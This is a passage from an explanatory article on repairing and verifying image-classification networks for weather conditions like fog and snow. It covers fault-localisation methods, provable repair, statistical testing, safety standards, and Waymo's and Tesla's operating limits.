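| Cats classified as dogs (CIFAR-10) | Arachne | 106 | 98 |
| Cats classified as dogs (CIFAR-10) | Fine-tuning | 549 | 452 |
| Shirts classified as T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | Arachne | 67 | 89 |
| Shirts classified as T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | Fine-tuning | 141 | 122 |

The paper concludes that Arachne is less disruptive than fine-tuning. Arachne caused fewer changes in total, but fine-tuning broke fewer images for each one it fixed. This result may slightly overstate fine-tuning's advantage, because fine-tuning was stopped when accuracy on the test images began to drop. The networks were also deliberately undertrained, which left easy improvements for both methods.

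Arachne's patch for cats mostly shifted the border between the cat and dog categories. It corrected the classification of about 90 cat images but made the network misclassify about 51 dog images that it had previously classified correctly. Sohn and colleagues say that such a patch changes the network's priorities and doesn't teach it anything new. On a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, they attempted 20 successive repairs, each for one new failure. Fifteen succeeded, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net increase of about 115 errors.

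A revised version of *Arachne* (2019) uses a different search algorithm and reports that its patches corrected 61.3% of unseen failures, compared with 10.2% for another repair method.

### Other ways to locate a fault

Several methods also use passing images to rank weights. NeuRecoverLite, described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), selects weights that affect failing images but not passing ones. Its predecessor, *NeuRecover* (2022), compares the network with earlier stages of its training. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), it looks for weights that have become harmful for images the network used to classify correctly. A customer who has only the finished network can't make this comparison.

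A neuron can be highly active during failures without causing them. CARE, a method from 2022, therefore estimates each neuron's causal effect on the output, meaning how the output would change if the neuron's value were different. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) instead uses a neuron's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all combinations of the other neurons. Twenty neurons already have about a million combinations, so the method approximates the values and narrows the search from coarse to fine.

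### Provable repair

Arachne's search can fail without showing whether a repair exists. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a method that either finds the smallest change to one layer that corrects every listed input or proves that no change to that layer can, within the paper's construction.

Their own small example shows how it works. A network with two relevant weights, both equal to 1, computes

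y = −max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x − 1)

The network outputs −0.5 for x = 0.5 and −1 for x = 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0.

In an ordinary network, changing a weight can switch a neuron on or off. At x = 0.5 the second neuron is off, so raising w₂ has no effect until it passes 2, after which the output starts to rise. A solver would have to consider both the on and off cases for each neuron, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

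Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the output with the edited weights, using the on-off pattern from the first. Before any edit, this decoupled network gives exactly the same answers as the original. Because the pattern no longer changes with the weights, the outputs after changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ are

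- for x = 0.5: y = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₁
- for x = 1.5: y = −1 − 1.5Δ₁ + 1.5Δ₂

Both requirements are linear in the changes. They would not be if two layers changed at once, because the layers' changes would multiply each other. The first requirement is 0.6 ≤ Δ₁ ≤ 1, and the second requires Δ₂ to exceed Δ₁ by 0.533 to 0.667. The smallest total change is therefore Δ₁ = 0.6 and Δ₂ = 1.133, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

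A classifier must score the correct category higher than every other, which gives nine inequalities for each image of a digit. Standard linear programming software solves thousands of these inequalities together.

The method can also cover every point on a line between two images. Because each neuron here is either on or off, the line splits into pieces on which no neuron switches. The output changes linearly along each piece, so if both ends of a piece meet the requirements, every point between them does too.

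The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs that nobody listed. In the example, the original output passes smoothly through −1 at x = 1. The repaired output jumps there from −1.6 to about −0.47, because the second neuron's value, computed with its new weight, is already 1.13 when the neuron switches on. Two almost identical inputs can therefore get very different outputs.

*PRUNE* (2025) describes another approach, REASSURE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for the linear region around a failing input. This should limit side effects, but the patch may not correct errors on foggy images in other regions.

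### Foggy digits and other tests

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on fog with a small network for handwritten digits. They drew lines from clear digits to foggy versions of the same digits and required the right answer along each whole line. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled from these lines. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 10,000 other foggy digits and on their clear versions:

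| Repair | Fog, 10 lines | Clear, 10 lines | Fog, 100 lines | Clear, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 96.5 | 19.5 | 96.5 |
| Provable, middle layer | 50.2 | 95.2 | 62.4 | 94.1 |
| Provable, last layer | 51.6 | 90.8 | 65.5 | 90.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 23.7 | 40.5 | 57.2 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 47.0 | 88.2 | 79.5 | 93.3 |

With 10 lines, provable repair of the middle layer beat both versions of fine-tuning in fog and in clear weather. With 100 lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate was 17 points better in fog and lost only 0.8 points more on clear digits. Sotoudeh and Thakur call such advantages slight, which understates this one. They are right that fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. With 50 lines, the higher rate left the network about 11% accurate on both test sets, little better than guessing.

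With 100 lines, repairing the middle layer took almost 11 minutes, nearly all of it in the linear programming solver. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, and the better fine-tuning run took less than two seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the first layer because its 784 inputs would have created too many unknowns. Yet fine-tuning experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that layers near the input are often the best place to correct for a corruption.

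The fog results also show how little the guarantee covers. The repaired network was guaranteed to classify infinitely many images along 100 lines correctly, but it still misclassified more than a third of the other foggy digits. Such a line also doesn't contain every density of real fog. In a street scene with a transmission of 22% at 50 m and 5% at 100 m, the image halfway between clear and foggy has transmissions of 61% and 52%, whereas real fog with 61% at 50 m would have 37% at 100 m.

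Provable repair did better on failures with no common cause. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 752 photographs that image networks often misclassify and repaired SqueezeNet, a small image network, to classify them all correctly. Repairing the best layer reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 for fine-tuning. They chose that layer using the same ordinary photographs, so the true loss may be a little higher.

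The clearest success was with a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. After provable repair, it correctly handled 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe cases not used in the repair, and it made no errors on 5,466 cases it had previously handled correctly. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the unsafe cases but introduced errors in 650 previously correct ones. That network has only five inputs and a precise safety rule, whereas nobody can state a similarly precise rule for what a pedestrian looks like in fog.

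### Transformers and language models

Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*, adapted Arachne's approach to a vision transformer. Their program combines Arachne's two measures with a third, which is high for neurons that are active during failures and vary differently on failing and passing images. It edits weights in the feed-forward part of the last block, which contains about 4.7 million. The averages below cover 18 sets of class confusions:

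| Method | Weights edited | Target failures fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

For each set, RepTran fixed about 15 of the roughly 20 target failures among the test images, but it also broke 1.5% of nearly 9,000 correct answers, which means about 130 new errors. The patches may have corrected other errors too, which these counts leave out. Even so, the trade-off, which Ishimoto and colleagues call reasonable, seems worthwhile only if the target errors are much more serious than the new ones.

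Ordinary fine-tuning of the same part of the network did at least as well as RepTran. It fixed more target failures in 15 of the 18 sets, broke fewer correct answers in ten, and took at most 3% of RepTran's time in 17. Its average break rate was 20% higher in relative terms. Ishimoto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but two sets account for almost all of the difference.

Linear programming worked poorly with 200 categories and ran out of time in five of nine sets. It worked better after one pass of fine-tuning. Together, the two steps fixed 5% more failures than RepTran and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer.

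In a test on a much larger scale, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a language model with 27 billion weights found damage in a copy of itself, where researchers had put random values into eight rows of one weight table. It identified the damaged table by comparing the largest and typical weights of many tables. The largest weight in the damaged rows was 10.1, up from 0.071. The model capped the values but did not restore the originals. When the model edited its own undamaged weights, most edits made it worse, although the final one improved every test score.

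### Does a weather weakness sit in a few weights?

Deliberately damaged weights are easy to locate because they look abnormal. But a network that fails in fog may have no abnormal weights, since its weights work well in clear air.

Editing 472 chosen weights worked better than editing 472 random ones, which shows that some weights influence a failure far more than others, but not that these weights are faulty. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran's choices with those of an Arachne variant that edits the same number of weights. The median overlap was 0.13, or about 109 shared weights for two lists of 472. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the weights differed. The two methods still repaired about equally well with 472 weights, so many different small edits can evidently correct the same confusion.

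Faulty weights are harder to locate when the failures are of mixed types. When Arachne targeted cats classified as dogs, 30 runs made about 163 selections in total, covering only 86 different weights. With randomly mixed failures, about 168 selections covered 145 different weights, and the share of failures fixed fell from 49% to 18%. Fog causes many kinds of misclassification at once, so it probably resembles the mixed case.

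Even a simple weakness may not be confined to a few weights. Correcting for uniform haze, for example, means rescaling the whole first layer. Arachne and RepTran can't make this correction because they edit only the last layer or block.

A repair can still be small if it changes numbers that control whole channels, as re-estimating the stored statistics did on CIFAR-10-C. *ArchRepair Block Level Architecture Oriented Repairing for Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also goes beyond single weights and repairs a whole block, including its architecture.

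Arachne and RepTran were tested on class confusions, so their results don't show whether the weights behind weather-related failures can be found and edited. An engineer could test this by splitting the foggy failures into two random halves, locating suspicious weights for each, and comparing the lists. The engineer could then fine-tune three copies of the network, changing only the weights that appear on both lists in the first, an equal number of random weights in the second, and the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers in the third. If tuning the located weights works no better on new foggy images than tuning the normalisation layers, there is little reason to search for them.

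## How can a repair be shown to hold?

Langford's procedure tests a retrained network on new photographs, but with the same 50 archived raindrops used in its training examples. A good score shows that the network can handle those raindrops. It doesn't show how well the network handles other drops or real water on a lens, or whether it has become worse at anything else.

### What to test

A test of a repaired network needs at least five parts:

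| Part of the test | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| New contexts of the same condition | The network learned only the contexts used in the repair |
| Real examples of the condition | The repair fits the simulation but not the weather |
| Other conditions, such as night or snow | The repair weakened the network elsewhere |
| Clean images | The repair does harm in ordinary use |
| Answers compared image by image with the original network's | New errors are hiding behind an unchanged average |

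Some of the new contexts should differ clearly from those used in the repair. If the repair used drops with radii of 0.10 and 0.20, a drop with a radius of 0.15 is an easy test. An engineer can reserve a whole range of conditions for testing, such as all drops in the upper left of the picture or the densest fog.

The last comparison needs no extra images. Suppose the original network gets 9,100 of 10,000 clean images right and the repaired one gets 9,120. That looks like a small gain, but the repair may have corrected 200 answers and broken 180, which is 2% of the formerly correct ones. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance:

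(200 − 180)² / (200 + 180) = 1.05

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in only 5% of cases, so 1.05 is no evidence that average accuracy has changed. Someone should still check the 180 new errors. If they are all trucks mistaken for cars, the repair may be acceptable, but five newly missed pedestrians could be enough to reject it.

The engineer should set the acceptable limits before the test. If the network fails and the engineer repairs it again, the test images have influenced the result, so it is wise to keep one set of images unused until the final test.

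### Counting rare failures

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failure in n independent trials, to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. Every failure that does occur raises the number of trials needed:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
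|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Simulation makes it easy to reach such numbers without learning much. Applying 50 raindrops to six photographs gives 300 tests, but if a photograph is easy, the network will probably get most of its 50 versions right. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

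n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

where m is the number of tests per photograph and r the correlation between results on the same photograph. With r = 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 12 independent ones. Twelve successes in a row only show that the failure rate is probably below 22%.

Testing a network on 10,000 photographs with the same 50 raindrops shows very precisely how it performs with those drops, but it may still fail on nearly every photograph with some other drop. If 50 randomly chosen drops include none that cause such failures, drops of that kind could still make up as much as 5.8% of all drops. This calculation is invalid for Enki's archive because a search, not random sampling, selected the contexts. It is better to draw a new random context for every photograph, with probabilities that match actual use, and to take the photographs from many different drives.

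### Proving the answer for a whole range

Certification replaces the sample with a proof. For one image x with label y and a set G of contexts, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

f(T(g, x)) = y for every g in G

G might contain every brightness change between −0.2 and 0.2, which is infinitely many contexts. Provable repair gave a similar guarantee for listed inputs by changing the weights, whereas a verifier does not change them.

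The usual method is to compute bounds for every neuron. Suppose two neurons produce

h₁ = max(0, 1 + 2b) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 + 2b)

where b is the change in brightness, and the network answers "car" as long as h₁ − h₂ is positive. For b between −0.2 and 0.2, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. In the worst combination the difference is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the proof fails. But no value of b produces that combination, because the two neurons rise and fall together and the true difference is always 0.5.

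Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. For b from −0.2 to 0, the difference is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and for b from 0 to 0.2 it is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. This proves both halves, and therefore the whole range. Real verifiers split ranges this way many times and use sloping lines as bounds to keep track of neurons whose values change together. They end with a proof, a counterexample or, if they reach the time limit, no answer, which leaves open whether the network fails.

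Brightness is easy to verify because every pixel changes in proportion to b. Blur is also easy if g sets the mix between the sharp picture and one blurred copy. In a rotation, each pixel takes its value from a different place as the angle changes, so the verifier has to work with small ranges of angle.

Fog with a known depth map also has only one parameter, β, but it can change pixels a lot. The dark coat at 50 m in the earlier fog example brightens by about 170 of the 255 brightness steps as β rises from 0 to 0.06. If a verifier can handle pixel ranges at most two steps wide, it needs at least 85 separate proofs for this one photograph. Fewer proofs can suffice if the verifier takes into account that all pixels depend on the same β.

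Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019 for adversarial attacks, works on much larger networks because it needs only their answers. For brightness, the program makes many copies of the image with random changes drawn from a bell curve of width σ, and takes a majority vote. If a share p of all such copies gets the winning answer, the vote stays the same for any further change up to

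σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, that is 0.13. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network's single answer, so the system must run the network many times for every image. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from a finite number of copies.

All these guarantees apply to one image at a time, and only to the contexts that T can produce. Dirt and snow have no simple T. One can instead use a generative network, such as those Robey trained on summer and winter scenes, and verify the generator and classifier together. The proof holds for every picture the generator can make within the chosen range, but real snow may look different from those pictures.

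### How large a network can be verified?

An annual competition gives an idea of the current scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems in 30 groups, from aircraft collision avoidance to image classification. These are some of the image problems, with the average time limit for each:

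| Network | Parameters | What may change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | One pixel, several or all 150,528 input values | 20 minutes |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by one of 255 steps | 100 seconds |
| Digit classifier with a generator | 342,000 to 855,000 | A learned slanting of the digit | 5 minutes |

Some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters change only a single pixel, a far smaller change than fog makes. The transformers better indicate how hard verification is. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of clean images correctly, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. The vision transformer in the adaptation experiments, with 86 million weights, is more than a thousand times as large. For object detection, the competition uses a reduced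 version of YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a problem counts as verified if at least one box still identifies the object.

Research teams and companies proposed these problems for a competition with limited computing time, whereas a developer could spend days on one proof. Even so, certification is far from handling a large detector that processes full-size street scenes. At present it can support little more than a claim about a small network or a simple condition.

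A verifier can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, and one group of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch faulty proofs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while networks run with rounded numbers, so results very close to the border can depend on the software that runs the network. An AI coding program wrote most of the second-place tool over two months, according to the tool's developers. This is a reason to check an important result with a second tool, though it doesn't make the first tool's proofs wrong.

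### Putting the evidence together

No single test or proof covers a whole car, so engineers combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a fog repair, the main claim could be that the car is safe in fog with at least 100 m visibility. This would depend on smaller claims:

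- The repaired network finds pedestrians at the distance the car needs for braking (evidence: tests on real fog).
- Performance in clear weather has not become worse (evidence: the image-by-image comparison).
- The car notices when visibility falls below 100 m and slows down in time (evidence: tests of the monitor and the brakes).

Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to see. If all the evidence for the first claim comes from simulation, a reviewer can ask what supports the assumption that simulated fog is close enough to real fog. Langford extended the idea to robots that change their own behaviour, using an assurance case, written in a standard graphical notation, that software can re-evaluate while the robot operates.

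People may write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A reviewer who is independent of the developers and looks for counterexamples provides some protection against this.

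### Standards for hazards nobody has listed

Older safety standards for cars mainly deal with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. It divides situations into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known hazards, justify why the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after release.

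A successful repair moves a known hazard into the harmless group. Any repair can also create unknown hazards, so the search for failures has to start again with the repaired network.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It lists many topics that the case must either address or give a reason for omitting, but sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. Developers must also define measurable indicators that would reveal, during operation, if an assumption in the case was wrong. For the fog repair, one indicator could be how often the radar finds an object that the camera network missed.

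ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It requires safety requirements for the AI component, evidence that the training and test data suit those requirements, and an assurance argument that engineers maintain after release. It is the closest of the three to network repair, though it doesn't specify how accurate a network must be in fog.

These standards are voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires them, and a regulator may not check the evidence. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a city official in Colorado told the council that Waymo had certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box, and that no public official had given an opinion on it.

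### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this resilience. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, a duty that matters for test-time adaptation.

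These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 15 mostly doesn't apply to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account in future.

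A repair can count as a substantial modification under the Act and require a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar procedure called a predetermined change control plan. Under its guidance, final since December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the planned changes; a protocol for data, retraining, testing and release; and an assessment of benefits and risks. If the FDA has authorised the plan and the maker follows it, an update needs no new application. The maker of a network for retinal photographs could, for example, plan to add a new type of camera and state in advance how accurate the updated network must be on both old and new cameras. Repairing the network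 for an unforeseen condition may require a new application, because the plan won't cover it.

### Staying out of the condition

The alternative to repair is to leave the network as it is and not use it in fog. The operator can do this quickly by excluding fog from the operational design domain.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A detector makes one serious error per 100,000 hours in clear weather and one per 1,000 hours in fog, and fog makes up 2% of the time. The table shows the errors in 100,000 hours of planned service:

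| Course | Clear weather | Fog | Total | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.98 | 2.00 | 2.98 | none |
| Stop in fog, recognising 90% of it | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.8% |
| Repair that halves errors in fog | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.98 | none |
| Same repair, clear-weather errors up by half | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 | none |

Stopping in fog is the better choice here, and it requires no proof that the network works in fog. But the system has to recognise fog or rely on a forecast, and a car can enter a fog bank mid-trip. If it were foggy 30% of the time, as it might be in some ports, few operators would accept the lost service, and a repair would be worth much more effort. An operator can also combine the two by excluding the condition at once, repairing and testing the network, and then lifting the restriction in steps.

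### Waymo and the snow

Waymo described such a gradual extension in October 2025. Its four steps are to understand the challenge, design a solution, validate it, and expand the service with rules about when the cars may run in local conditions. Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, with ice or slush on the road. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, slows the car when grip is poor, and shares one car's measurements with the rest of the fleet.

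The post gives no failure rates and no limits, such as a depth of snow at which the cars stop. The tens of thousands of miles it mentions support only a modest claim. If 60,000 miles with one version of the software had produced no serious failure, the rate would probably be below one in 20,000 miles. American roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles, so showing by driving alone that a system does no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death. Simulation and closed courses are therefore worth using as well, provided someone has checked how well they match real snow.

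A year later, the extension was still in progress. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 but was still testing in winter conditions in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) describes tests in Alaska with a specialist at the wheel. These tests provide real examples of winter conditions while a person can still prevent a crash.

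Restricting the conditions in which a system operates can interrupt its service. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and tightened its weather limits. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports that Waymo's service in that city stopped for five months. In November several of its cars stalled in heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it halted service there for a day. The following week, on 23 November, it suspended service there again because it expected heavy rain and flooding. Regulators can also impose limits. By then, California's regulator had barred Waymo's taxis from freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites.

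### Tesla and the night

Tesla limited the hours its robotaxis could run. On 3 October 2026 it moved the end of service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, notes that the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight when it started in June 2025, so Tesla had shortened the hours before extending them. OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) rightly treats these limits separately from the federal investigation of Tesla's warning system, which concerns cars with a human driver.

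A time limit is easy to enforce because checking it doesn't require telling fog from haze, but it is a crude substitute for the condition itself. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so even with the 10 p.m. limit the cars drove in the dark for almost three hours every evening. The limit reduced encounters with dark animals but didn't eliminate them.

Stopping service at night was also expensive, because a car that runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. stands idle for a third of the day. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) calls how much each vehicle is used a key variable for the business. In September, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, had said that the next part of a planned software version would make night service possible.

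On 12 November, 40 days after Musk's remark about kittens, Tesla announced that its robotaxis now ran around the clock in every city they served. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many cars drive at night or whether they all do so without staff on board. The one-line announcement also contained no test results, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the new software detects grey animals on dark roads better than the old software did, or whether Tesla has decided to accept more risk.
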